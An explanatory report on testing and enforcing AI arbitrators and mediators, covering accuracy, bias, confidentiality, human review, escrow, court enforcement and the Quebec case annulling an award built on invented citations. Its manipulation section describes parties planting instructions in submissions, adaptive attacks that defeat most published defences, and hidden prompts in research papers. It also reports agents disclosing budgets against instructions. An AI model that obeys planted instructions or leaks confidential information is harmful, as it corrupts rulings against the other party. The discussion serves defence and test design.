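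Legal reasoning seems to be harder for models than settling facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking the entrance exam for the Polish appeal board that hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% on legal knowledge when it could look up the law. Across all the models, the written rulings got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The human examiners worried that the rulings were fluent enough to fool an inexperienced lawyer. Newer models would probably do better, but the gap between knowing the law and applying it is a good reason to test both.

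Even when a model applies the law without mistakes, it may not decide as a person would. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent, and rewording its instructions did not make it behave like the judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a follow-up study on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the AI models made no such errors. Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

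*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals across about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models mostly ignored fairness, and when told to be fair, they disregarded the legal rules. The human participants balanced law and fairness.

This matters in the dataset dispute, where the contract requires 95% accuracy and the true figure is 93.5%. A neutral told to apply the contract might order a full refund, while the same neutral told to be fair might order a small price cut, so one line of the operator's instructions would decide the case. The companies should run the dispute under both instructions before they accept the neutral and, if the results differ, write the instruction they choose into the contract.

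Some contract terms, such as a duty to deliver within a "reasonable" time, have no single right interpretation. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares human and model answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The two sets differed by more than chance on 23 questions, but the separation was very large on only four. The main difference was that the human answers varied far more. A neutral built on such a model would give a sensible answer, but that answer would not show that half the people in the survey might have disagreed.

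Human experts are expensive, so developers often have another AI model grade the rulings. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an AI grader and four legal experts assessed the same 50 appeal cases. Their agreement on the outcome had a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this substantial, although it is moderate on the usual scale.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI graders scored how comprehensive some legal analyses were. They agreed with each other much more (0.41) than three human graders did (0.09), but each AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33), perhaps partly because the human scores were so inconsistent. All the graders, human and AI, still ranked the three systems under test in the same order. So an AI grader may be good enough for choosing between two neutrals, but not for judging whether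 one ruling is right.

A tester who scores only the choice of winner can also miss bad reasoning. *DRAssist* (2025) proposes comparing the AI's answers with the real decision on which party had the stronger case, whether each demand succeeded, and whether each argument was strong or weak. In the dataset dispute, a tester would score the refund demand separately from the seller's argument about measurement error. If the companies trade again, they will rely on the neutral's view of that argument.

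### Would it decide the same way twice?

Wen and colleagues asked each model about each market three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in about 96% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 64%.

Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with built-in search gave the same answer three times in 86% of cases, but it had the lowest rate of agreement with the final results, at 71.4%. It missed 74 results and gave differing answers in only 36 cases, so in at least 38 cases it gave the same wrong answer all three times. Rerunning those cases would not have revealed the errors.

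By contrast, *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a test of fairness in Chinese court cases, reports considerable inconsistency in every model, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. Katz and Zamir compared models with people and found that the people's decisions varied far more. Both results can be true, because a model can vary from run to run and still vary less than a group of judges.

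Running a neutral three times on the same case is too few to reliably show that the case is borderline. If the neutral would rule for the buyer 90% of the time, all three runs will agree 73% of the time, and all of ten runs will agree 35% of the time. A 90% chance of seeing at least one different ruling takes 22 runs. At a dollar a run, that costs $22, which is affordable for a $5,000 dispute. If five of the 22 runs go the other way, the case is close and a person should decide it.

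### Do names, order or writing style matter?

*LLMs on Trial* found that every model it tested was biased by some irrelevant characteristics of the parties or the judge, and that these biases often resembled those of real courts. For example, researchers have found that Chinese courts tend to punish defendants with rural household registration more severely.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports more mixed results. A party's prestige influenced the models less than it influenced people, which is encouraging for a small company in a dispute with a famous one. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone because they have suffered harm. In a commercial dispute, this bias could favour whichever company describes its loss more vividly. Results also varied between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes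 refused to answer.

The best evidence on the effect of the order of submissions comes from *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had rated in an earlier experiment. Each case had one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. Each model rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials, with the passages in either order.

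People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o or the people. Telling the models to act as impartial legal experts made no reliable difference. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by 0.39 points.

In some trials, the researchers also asked for an interim rating halfway through, which raised GPT-4o's final ratings regardless of the order of the evidence, and GPT-5.2's when the incriminating evidence came last. Staged procedures could have the same problem. In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, the buyer files first and replies last, and the system analyses the issues before it drafts the award. Nobody has published a test of whether this helps claimants. An operator could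 check by running each case in both orders, and send the case to a human arbitrator if the rulings differ.

A neutral might also prefer arguments written by its own model, since researchers have found that models tend to rate their own writing above other text. No published test of legal rulings seems to have measured this, but one is easy to design. The tester has model X write the buyer's argument and model Y write the seller's, using the same facts, then swaps the two writers. A neutral built on X may prefer X's text because X writes better, so the tester repeats the exercise with a neutral built on Y. If both neutrals prefer X's text, X is the better writer, but if each prefers its own model's text, they are biased.

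### Does it keep secrets?

In the mediation, the buyer privately revealed that it needed clean data in ten days. A tester can create two versions of that private conversation, one with a ten-day deadline and one with a sixty-day deadline, and show a third party only the messages the mediator sends the seller. If the third party can guess the version more than half the time, the mediator is leaking information. Some leakage is unavoidable, because the seller can infer a deadline from a proposal to relabel the rows by Friday. The test should therefore focus on facts that the buyer told the mediator not to share.

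To test an AI arbitrator, the tester can add information to the file that the arbitrator should never consider, such as the seller's earlier offer of $2,500, and tell it to ignore the offer. If the award moves towards $2,500, the companies need to keep offers out of the file.

No measured results on AI neutrals are available for either test. In Zhu's bargaining experiment, many buyers' agents disclosed their budgets even though they were instructed not to, so instructing a neutral to keep information confidential is poor protection on its own.

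These tests also cannot show what the operator does with the files. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Artificial Intelligence In The Hearing Room* (2026) calls loss of confidentiality a more everyday risk of AI in arbitration than invented citations. The companies can reduce this risk only through the contract, by setting how long the operator may keep the files, who can read them and whether it may train models on them.

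### Can a party manipulate it?

A party can submit fabricated evidence, overwhelm the neutral with long documents, or include text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as evidence. A&O Shearman's *Generative AI And International Arbitration* (2026) reports that a panel of lawyers and experts saw all three as risks, and thought them worse in fast, documents-only cases, where the tribunal has less time to notice them. AI neutrals will mostly handle cases of this kind. People have already tried planting instructions in research papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with text asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews.

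There are no public figures for how often planted instructions work on an AI arbitrator. The nearest figures come from tests of agents that read emails and files containing such instructions. In 2024 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues found that these attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% once a separate program screened the text. In October 2025, however, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

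A low attack success rate in a supplier's own test means little unless the testers had time to adapt their attacks. A party to a dispute has that time if it can run the neutral's model on its own computers. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, a party that tries 100 variations in private has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, and it then submits only that one.

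Screening helps against careless attackers. Several other measures work even if the screening fails:

- The neutral should have no power to move money, so the worst a successful attack can achieve is a wrong ruling that somebody can still stop.
- The other side should receive the same plain text that the neutral reads, because it has the strongest reason to look for tricks.
- The operator should keep the exact model and instructions private, or change them between test runs and real cases, so that parties cannot practise on a copy.
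- A party that tries to manipulate the neutral should lose its fee and, if the contract allows, the case.

Keeping the model private from the parties need not stop the operator from naming it to the institution that checks for conflicts of interest.

A neutral can also rerun a suspicious case without one of the documents. If removing a two-page cover letter reverses the ruling while removing the test report changes nothing, a person should read the cover letter.

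### How much testing is enough

Testing on real cases takes far too long. Consider a forum where two kinds of company, say large and small, would each win half of the cases before a fair neutral. The forum suspects that the large ones win more often. The number of cases it needs is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

where p is the large companies' true share of wins. The 1.96 limits the chance of accusing a fair neutral to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a biased one. If large companies win 55% of cases, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.418 = 1.398 and the denominator is 0.05, so n is about 780.

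| True split of wins | Cases needed | Years at 100 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 47 | About half a year |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | About 2 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 | About 8 |
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 | About 49 |

Few operators will keep the same model for two years, let alone eight, and the count restarts with each new version. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of company bring equally strong cases, which is rarely true.

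Constructed cases avoid both problems. The tester writes a dispute between a large company and a small one, has the neutral decide it, then swaps the two names and has the neutral decide it again. Suppose the same company wins both times in 20% of the cases, and the large company wins three-quarters of those. Large companies then win 55% of all the rulings, the same tilt as before, but the tester can ignore every case in which the names made no difference. About 30 of the remaining cases are enough to distinguish a 75–25 split from an even one, so the tester needs about 150 cases in total. The 300 rulings might take an afternoon.

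| What to test | Size of the test | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rulings | 384 cases that experts have already decided | A score of 90% is accurate to within about three points |
| Same ruling twice | 100 cases, 22 runs each | The test has found about nine in ten of the cases with a 10% chance of going the other way |
| Names, order or model family | 150 cases, two runs each, for every change | A tilt of 55 to 45 would probably have shown up |
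| Secrets | 300 private talks without a leak | The leak rate is probably below 1% |
| Manipulation | 300 failed attacks | Attacks of the same kind probably work less than 1% of the time |

Correctness is by far the most expensive thing to test. If three arbitrators each spent an hour on each of the 384 cases at $400 an hour, they would cost about $460,000. A forum or trade association could share this cost among its members. Testers can also save money by building cases whose correct outcome they already know. For example, they can take a clean dataset, alter exactly 6.5% of the labels, and write a contract that says what should happen at 93.5% accuracy. This shows whether the neutral can follow a clear contract, but not how it would handle an unclear one.

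Constructed cases are also tidier than real ones. A neutral that passes them may still fail on a real dispute with missing emails and two versions of the contract, so the tests should include some past disputes with the names removed. The operator should repeat the cheap tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Arguments for and against AI neutrals

*We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) describes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap. Each claim is partly true.

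An AI neutral can rule within minutes, which suits agents that trade at all hours. But exchanging documents takes up most of an arbitration. With the AI Arbitrator, that stage can take eight weeks, compared with five business days for the final ruling. Agents could exchange documents faster, though their principals would still want time to check what an agent admits. The value of speed depends on how much money is held up. At 10% interest, keeping $5,000 in escrow for eight weeks costs about $77, or about $77,000 for a company with 1,000 such disputes.

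The low cost is a better argument, because the usual alternative for a small claim is no ruling at all. Suppose an AI neutral is right in 85% of $250 disputes and a human arbitrator in 95%. The human's extra accuracy is worth $25 a case, far less than an hour of the arbitrator's time costs. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts could try AI in minor cases if every party consents. He was contesting a traffic ticket at the time and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

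Testers can also rerun an AI neutral's decision. Bridget McCormack, the American Arbitration Association's president, argues in *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* that people accept opaque human decisions despite decades of research on their limits. Posner objects that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, which is also true of human judges. With an AI neutral, however, a tester can delete an argument and see whether the ruling changes, provided the operator has saved the exact version and files. The association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) reports that only 22% of 500 senior leaders at large companies were very confident that they could produce evidence of their AI governance decisions for an auditor.

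An AI neutral has no career or friendships to protect, but its maker and operator have commercial interests. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests inevitably shape language models, making them unreliable judges of what words mean. Disclosure and the name-swap test can reveal a preference for particular companies, but they are less likely to reveal a subtler one, such as a habit of reading unclear software contracts in the supplier's favour. Testers would have to swap the roles of buyer and supplier, as well as the names, to find that habit.

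Shared blind spots seem to me the most serious objection for companies with many disputes, because consistent errors do not cancel out. Suppose a neutral decides 1,000 claims of $100 each and gets 100 wrong. If the errors fall randomly on both sides, a company's net gain or loss will usually be within about $2,000. If they all go against the company, it loses $10,000. However, a tester can find a consistent error and the companies can write their next contract around it, which they can't do with random errors.

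Human neutrals are not very consistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a study published in 1981 in which 208 US federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. Rebecca Helm, Andrew Wistrich and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave similar test cases to experienced arbitrators and judges, and reported in 2016 that the arbitrators were just as prone to intuitive mistakes. No study seems to have measured how often two commercial arbitrators would disagree about the same case, so claims that AI is more consistent than arbitrators rest on evidence about judges.

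A stronger agent may also write more persuasive arguments. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the stronger model got better prices without the others noticing, and the same could happen before an AI neutral. But AI may also reduce the advantage wealthy parties already get from hiring better lawyers, because a good agent costs much less than a good lawyer. A forum could reduce the gap further by giving both sides the same drafting tool. Testers can measure the remaining advantage by having a strong and a weak model argue the same case, then swap sides.

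The last objection is that nobody is accountable for an AI's ruling. Under guidelines from several arbitration bodies, summarised in Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration*, arbitrators must not hand the decision to AI, and the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators adds that they must bear responsibility for it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that producing the words of a ruling isn't enough to make it a legitimate interpretation of the law. Posner similarly wants a human to decide evenly balanced cases "so we can argue about it."

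This objection is more convincing for courts than for a private dispute over a dataset. Losing parties usually cannot sue a human arbitrator for a bad decision, so arbitrators are accountable mainly because they sign their decisions and have a reputation to protect. An arbitrator's authority also comes from the parties' consent, which a judge does not need. Companies can consent to an AI neutral too, although that consent means less if an agent accepted the clause unread. The contract could require the operator to refund its fee and pay compensation for failures that a third party can check, such as using the wrong version or leaking a secret. A clause covering poor judgement would be much harder to write.

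### What users say

Most surveys have asked lawyers and arbitrators, who may see AI neutrals differently from the companies that would use them. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) gives the results of a survey by the association and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who don't, although concerns remained. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trust it are also more likely to use it.

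Older arbitrators were much more sceptical. *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* (Cameron, 2026) describes a survey of the National Academy of Arbitrators from late 2024. Of the 219 members who replied, 87% did not use AI at all as neutrals, and 28% rejected the idea outright. Others cited lack of knowledge (17%), ethics and trust (15%) or their coming retirement (11%). The average member is well over 70, so their successors may feel differently. None of the 15 Californian arbitrators Cameron asked admitted to drafting awards with AI. One said the parties had paid for his reasons, not an AI system's.

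Lawyers are using AI much more, but they don't fully trust it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cites a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London in which 64% of arbitration practitioners already used AI for research and 91% expected to within five years. In a LexisNexis survey of 543 British legal professionals, 94% used AI for legal work, but 83% worried about inaccurate or invented information, up from 57% at the start of 2024. Legal Cheek's *Hallucinations top lawyers’ AI worry list, research finds* (2026) reports that 53% also worried about leaks of confidential data. Being able to check a source seems to help, since 81% felt more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources.

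An AI neutral may invent citations, which is a good reason to let it cite only documents in the file and provisions from a fixed legal database. A program can then check that every cited source exists, but not whether a cited provision supports the ruling.

### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

The American Arbitration Association relies on human review to make its AI Arbitrator trustworthy. According to Akin Gump, the association says that an experienced arbitrator, trained to oversee the system, checks each output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er warns that the human arbitrator must actively edit the output rather than simply endorse it. A Québec court has annulled an award whose reasoning AI had written.

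No experiment has shown which of these roles arbitrators play when they review AI drafts, but the evidence from medicine is discouraging. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. An arbitrator has longer to think than a radiologist reading a scan, but may be no better at spotting an error in a well-written draft.

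Review can make rulings worse. Suppose 10% of the AI drafts are wrong, and the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones. If the reviewer corrects half of the wrong drafts, 6.8% of the final awards are wrong. If the reviewer corrects a fifth, 9.8% are wrong, which is barely better than no review. If the reviewer corrects less than 18% of the wrong drafts, review adds more errors than it removes.

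| Share of wrong drafts the reviewer catches | Wrong awards after review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 10.8% |

An institution can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in practice drafts, such as a misread clause or a refund calculated from the wrong accuracy figure. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. The reviewers shouldn't know which drafts contain errors, and the institution should include correct drafts to see how many the reviewers introduce errors into.

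The reviewer could also read the file and write down a result before seeing the AI draft. This is the best protection against simply approving the draft, but it costs nearly as much as having a human decide the case. The institution could require it in one case in 20, chosen at random after the arbitrator accepts the appointment. At three hours and $400 an hour, this would add an average of $60 to each case. It would also show how often an arbitrator who hasn't seen the draft disagrees with the AI system.

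## Making the outcome hold in law

After an arbitrator signs an award, someone still has to transfer the money. Suppose the arbitrator awards the dataset buyer a $2,000 refund and the seller refuses to pay. If the $5,000 price is still in escrow, the buyer can get its refund from there. Otherwise, the buyer has to ask a court to enforce the award.

### What escrow can and cannot do

The escrow holder may be a bank, a payment company or a program on a blockchain. The contract names the arbitrator whose ruling the escrow holder must follow and includes the arbitrator's public key. When the ruling arrives, a program checks the signature, reads the amount, and sends $2,000 to the buyer and $3,000 to the seller. This takes minutes, costs almost nothing and works equally well if the seller is abroad.

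But an escrow account can pay out only what it holds. If the bad labels ruined a training run and the arbitrator awards the buyer $20,000, the account covers a quarter of the award. Escrow also cannot make the seller relabel rows, and the account is empty if the buyer discovers the fault after the seller has collected the price.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the companies agreed to this arbitrator or that the procedure was fair. The loser can still take those objections to court, but by the time it wins an order for repayment, the other company may have spent the money. The escrow holder could instead wait to pay until the deadline for a court challenge, often three months. At 10% interest, that delay costs $125 on $5,000. Waiting makes sense for large sums, but paying at once is probably better for small ones.

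### What a court will enforce

In the United States, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award by filing it with the arbitration agreement. The Federal Arbitration Act gives the winner a year to do this. Confirmation turns the award into a court judgment, which the winner can use to seize money from the loser's bank account.

The Act allows a judge to set an award aside for fraud or corruption, an arbitrator's evident bias, serious misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, or a ruling beyond the arbitrator's powers. The loser has three months to request this. The judge does not decide the dispute again. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an award stands if the arbitrator was at least arguably interpreting the contract, even if the interpretation was seriously wrong. The seller in the dataset case therefore can't have an award set aside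 by showing that the arbitrator misread "95% accuracy", but it might by showing that someone other than the arbitrator made the decision.

More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. A court may refuse if the losing party proves one of a few defects, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, no fair chance to present its case, or a procedure other than the one the parties agreed on. A court may also refuse on its own initiative if enforcement would violate its country's public policy.

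A court cannot collect from a company with no assets, and enforcing a $2,000 award may cost more than $2,000. Companies that trade in small amounts should rely mainly on escrow and go to court only for losses that exceed the sum held.

### When software agreed to arbitrate

The Federal Arbitration Act requires a written agreement to arbitrate, and software can make one. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because electronic agents formed it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the party being bound. Determining when an agent's actions count as its principal's is harder.

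Suppose the purchasing agent that placed a $4,000 order despite its $1,000 limit accepted terms that include an arbitration clause. An arbitrator would decide a complaint about defective goods, but if the buyer argues that the agent had no power to bind it at all, a judge may have to decide that first. In *Sphere Drake v. All American* (2001), an insurer argued that its agent, a firm of human underwriters, had exceeded its authority when it signed contracts containing arbitration clauses. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that a judge, not the arbitrators, had to decide whether the insurer was bound.

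A company can mostly avoid this detour if a person with authority signs one arbitration agreement in advance, covering every order its agents place and any dispute about their authority. The mandate in Stone's draft could serve this purpose. The buyer might still get out of the $4,000 order, but it would have to make its case to the arbitrator.

### Settlements

A settlement between two companies is an ordinary contract, so enforcing it usually means suing for breach. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, in force since 2020, lets a party to a mediated settlement of an international commercial dispute ask a court to enforce it directly. That party must show the court the signed settlement and evidence that it came from mediation, such as the mediator's signature or a statement from the institution that ran the process. The court can refuse for a few reasons, including that the mediator seriously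 breached professional standards and the party resisting enforcement would not otherwise have settled.

The Singapore Convention on Mediation covers only mediated settlements, so it excludes deals that two agents negotiate directly. It defines mediation as trying to settle a dispute with the help of a "third person", and no court seems to have decided whether an AI mediator qualifies. The United States had signed but not ratified the convention, which had only about 20 members in 2025, far fewer than the New York Convention.

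Companies can avoid these problems by starting an arbitration, settling while it is under way, and asking the arbitrator to record the terms as an award. They should appoint the arbitrator before they settle, because a court might otherwise object that there was no dispute left to arbitrate.

### Must an arbitrator be human?

Arbitration statutes were mostly written before anyone expected software to decide cases, but some define an arbitrator in terms that exclude it.

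| Place | What the statute provides | Could an AI system be the arbitrator? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Only a natural person may act (Code of Civil Procedure, art. 1450) | No, in domestic cases |
| Netherlands | Parties may appoint any natural person with legal capacity (Code of Civil Procedure, art. 1023) | No |
| Portugal | Arbitrators must be natural persons with full capacity (Law 63/2011, art. 9) | No |
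| Spain | Natural persons in full exercise of their civil rights may act (Law 60/2003, art. 13) | No |
| Scotland | Only an individual may act (Arbitration Act 2010, rule 3) | No |
| England and Wales | No express rule, but an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends on death (Arbitration Act 1996, s. 26) | Probably not |
| Germany | No express rule, though the code refers to the "person" whom the parties approach | Unsettled |
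| United States | The Federal Arbitration Act does not define an arbitrator | Unsettled |

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* argues that the French rule in article 1450 would also strengthen a challenge to an international award. This is uncertain, because the code's list of domestic rules that also apply to international cases does not include it.

Two companies could still agree in their contract to follow an AI system's ruling, much as they would accept an expert's measurement. If the loser refused to comply, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the New York Convention to enforce the ruling. Alternatively, a human arbitrator can adopt a ruling made elsewhere. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award in which a human arbitrator had adopted the decision of Kleros's jurors in a lease dispute, as the parties' clause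 provided. A human also signs the award in the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator process.

### The award with invented authorities

On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award because of the arbitrator's use of AI, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). As of August, the law firm Noerr knew of no earlier case in which a court had done so (*AI in arbitration*, 2026).

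The dispute concerned Osman, a residential care provider that had signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in 2019. Osman claimed about CAD 1,225,000 for the period before its first resident arrived in July 2022. A national agreement gave providers 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement, and both sides had to consent in writing to any extension. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ, the association representing the providers, sent its notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years late.

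The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim as too late. To support his view that such deadlines are valid, he cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and another arbitrator's award. None of them existed, and the reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. He cited other authorities only when summarising the parties' arguments, not in his own reasoning.

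A few days before their three months ran out, ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award. They argued that it violated public policy, because Quebec law forbids parties to agree on a limitation period other than the statutory one, which was three years here. The judge rejected this argument because a court can consider whether the result of an award conflicts with fundamental principles, but can't correct the arbitrator's interpretation of the law, even of a mandatory rule. In any case, the 90 days were a deadline for giving notice, not for suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract, reasoning that the right to sue arises, and the three years start, only after proper notice.

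The argument about procedure succeeded. The health authority pointed out that the code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. The judge agreed, but the code does list failure to follow the agreed procedure, and the parties had chosen a person and were entitled to that person's decision. He added that writing out reasons often reveals that a first impression was wrong, and that arbitrators must keep their deliberations from outsiders. Since every legal authority cited was fictitious, he inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his decision-making and failed to check the result. The judge did not need expert evidence that AI was involved, as long as its involvement was more likely than not.

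He then decided that the breach was serious enough to set the award aside. The false authorities were central to the award's reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that checking them might have changed the arbitrator's mind. He annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

This last step is the least convincing, since the Court of Appeal decision on notice clauses was a real authority that supported the same conclusion. Mayer Brown quotes a different account that Jeanniot gave to the journal *Global Arbitration Review*. He said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and relied on them in good faith without checking. If so, the tool only added authorities to a decision he had already made. A dated draft from before he used the tool would have been the best evidence for his account.

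The judge accepted that arbitrators may use AI to help with research, translation and citations, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. He added that minimal use of AI, or errors on a less important point, could lead to a different result. He did not decide what would happen on an ordinary appeal, where a court can uphold a decision because it is right. No appeal from his own judgment is known.

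The court also did not have to consider parties who agree to let AI decide. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that they could entrust part or all of the decision to an AI system, and would then have little room to seek annulment for that reason. This is plausible, since the court annulled the award for departing from the parties' agreement, but it remains untested.

### The challenge that never reached the AI question

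An American case raised a similar complaint a year earlier. LaPaglia, a user of the online game shop Steam, had lost an arbitration against its operator, Valve. He received the award, nearly 30 pages long, over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the last written arguments. In his *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, he objected, among other things, that the arbitrator had combined his claims with those of 22 other people.

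LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, he relied partly on the arbitrator's remarks about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. The award also contained statements that nobody had put in evidence, such as one about horror elements on the children's platform Roblox. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a person had written the passage, and it answered that the text was probably AI-generated.

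Valve replied that there was no evidence the arbitrator had used AI, and that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for citing cases that AI had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 without considering who had used AI.

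The court dismissed LaPaglia's petition because it lacked jurisdiction. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not give federal courts the power to hear such cases. A challenger needs another basis, such as a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), judges may not look beyond the petition to see whether the original dispute involved federal law. LaPaglia's case was too small to meet the $75,000 threshold, and there is no known appeal.

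The $5,000 dataset award would face the same obstacle if both companies were American, so either one would have to use a state court. If one were foreign and the New York Convention applied, a federal court could hear the case whatever the amount. A party that chooses the wrong court can lose its chance to challenge the award. The court dismissed LaPaglia's case eleven months after the award, when a new challenge might well have been too late.

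LaPaglia's evidence was also weaker than ARIHQ's. ARIHQ relied on case citations, and anyone can check whether a cited case exists. LaPaglia relied on odd prose and a stray fact, which could equally have come from a tired person, and on a chatbot's opinion about who wrote a passage, which adds very little.

### How other courts might rule

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the successful ground closely matches one in the New York Convention, so the reasoning could carry over to many countries. But most courts require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result. Noerr expects German courts to reach a similar outcome. In England, the challenger must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently, so an award like Jeanniot's might survive if a genuine authority supported the same result.

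English law also penalises a company that objects too late. Mayer Brown warns that if the seller cites an invented case during the arbitration and the buyer could have discovered this with reasonable diligence, the buyer may lose the right to object to it afterwards. Checking a citation takes minutes, so each side should check the other's citations.

A South African case from before generative AI shows how much the parties' consent can matter. In 1999, Dario Milo was an arbitrator's assistant and wrote the first draft of an award under the arbitrator's direction, which the losing company then tried to overturn. Milo (2026) recounts in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work and because the arbitrator had used his own judgement.

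Milo also describes a South African family case from July 2026, *FJL v TGO*, in which an acting judge's judgment contained 11 errors, including a case that did not exist. The appeal court made no finding that AI was responsible and left the children in their school, as the acting judge had ordered, but it referred the acting judge's conduct to the body that regulates lawyers. More such cases are likely. By mid-2026, practitioners were telling Law360 that AI was contributing to an increase in award challenges (*3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch*, 2026).

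### What arbitral bodies allow

The arbitral bodies agree that arbitrators must make the decision themselves, but differ on what else they may delegate to AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center prohibits delegating "any part" of the arbitrator's personal mandate. The Stockholm institute's guide prohibits delegating the decision. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators goes further in one respect, advising tribunals not to delegate legal research that could influence a decision. Read strictly, this would rule out using AI for most useful research, though the same guideline allows AI to process information under the arbitrator's independent judgement.

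Mondaq's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence For Its View On Legal Issues?* offers a more practical test based on what the arbitrator asks. Asking a system to find cases on limitation clauses is close to ordinary research, but asking which party has the stronger argument delegates the judge's task to it. An arbitrator in the dataset case could safely ask for decisions on measurement error in contracts, but not whether 93.5% breaches this contract.

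By that test, the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator conflicts with the association's guidance, because it drafts the award and the guidance forbids arbitrators to delegate their reasoned judgement. But both parties consent to the AI Arbitrator in advance. The guidance is also not legislation, though it can bind the parties if they write it into their agreement.

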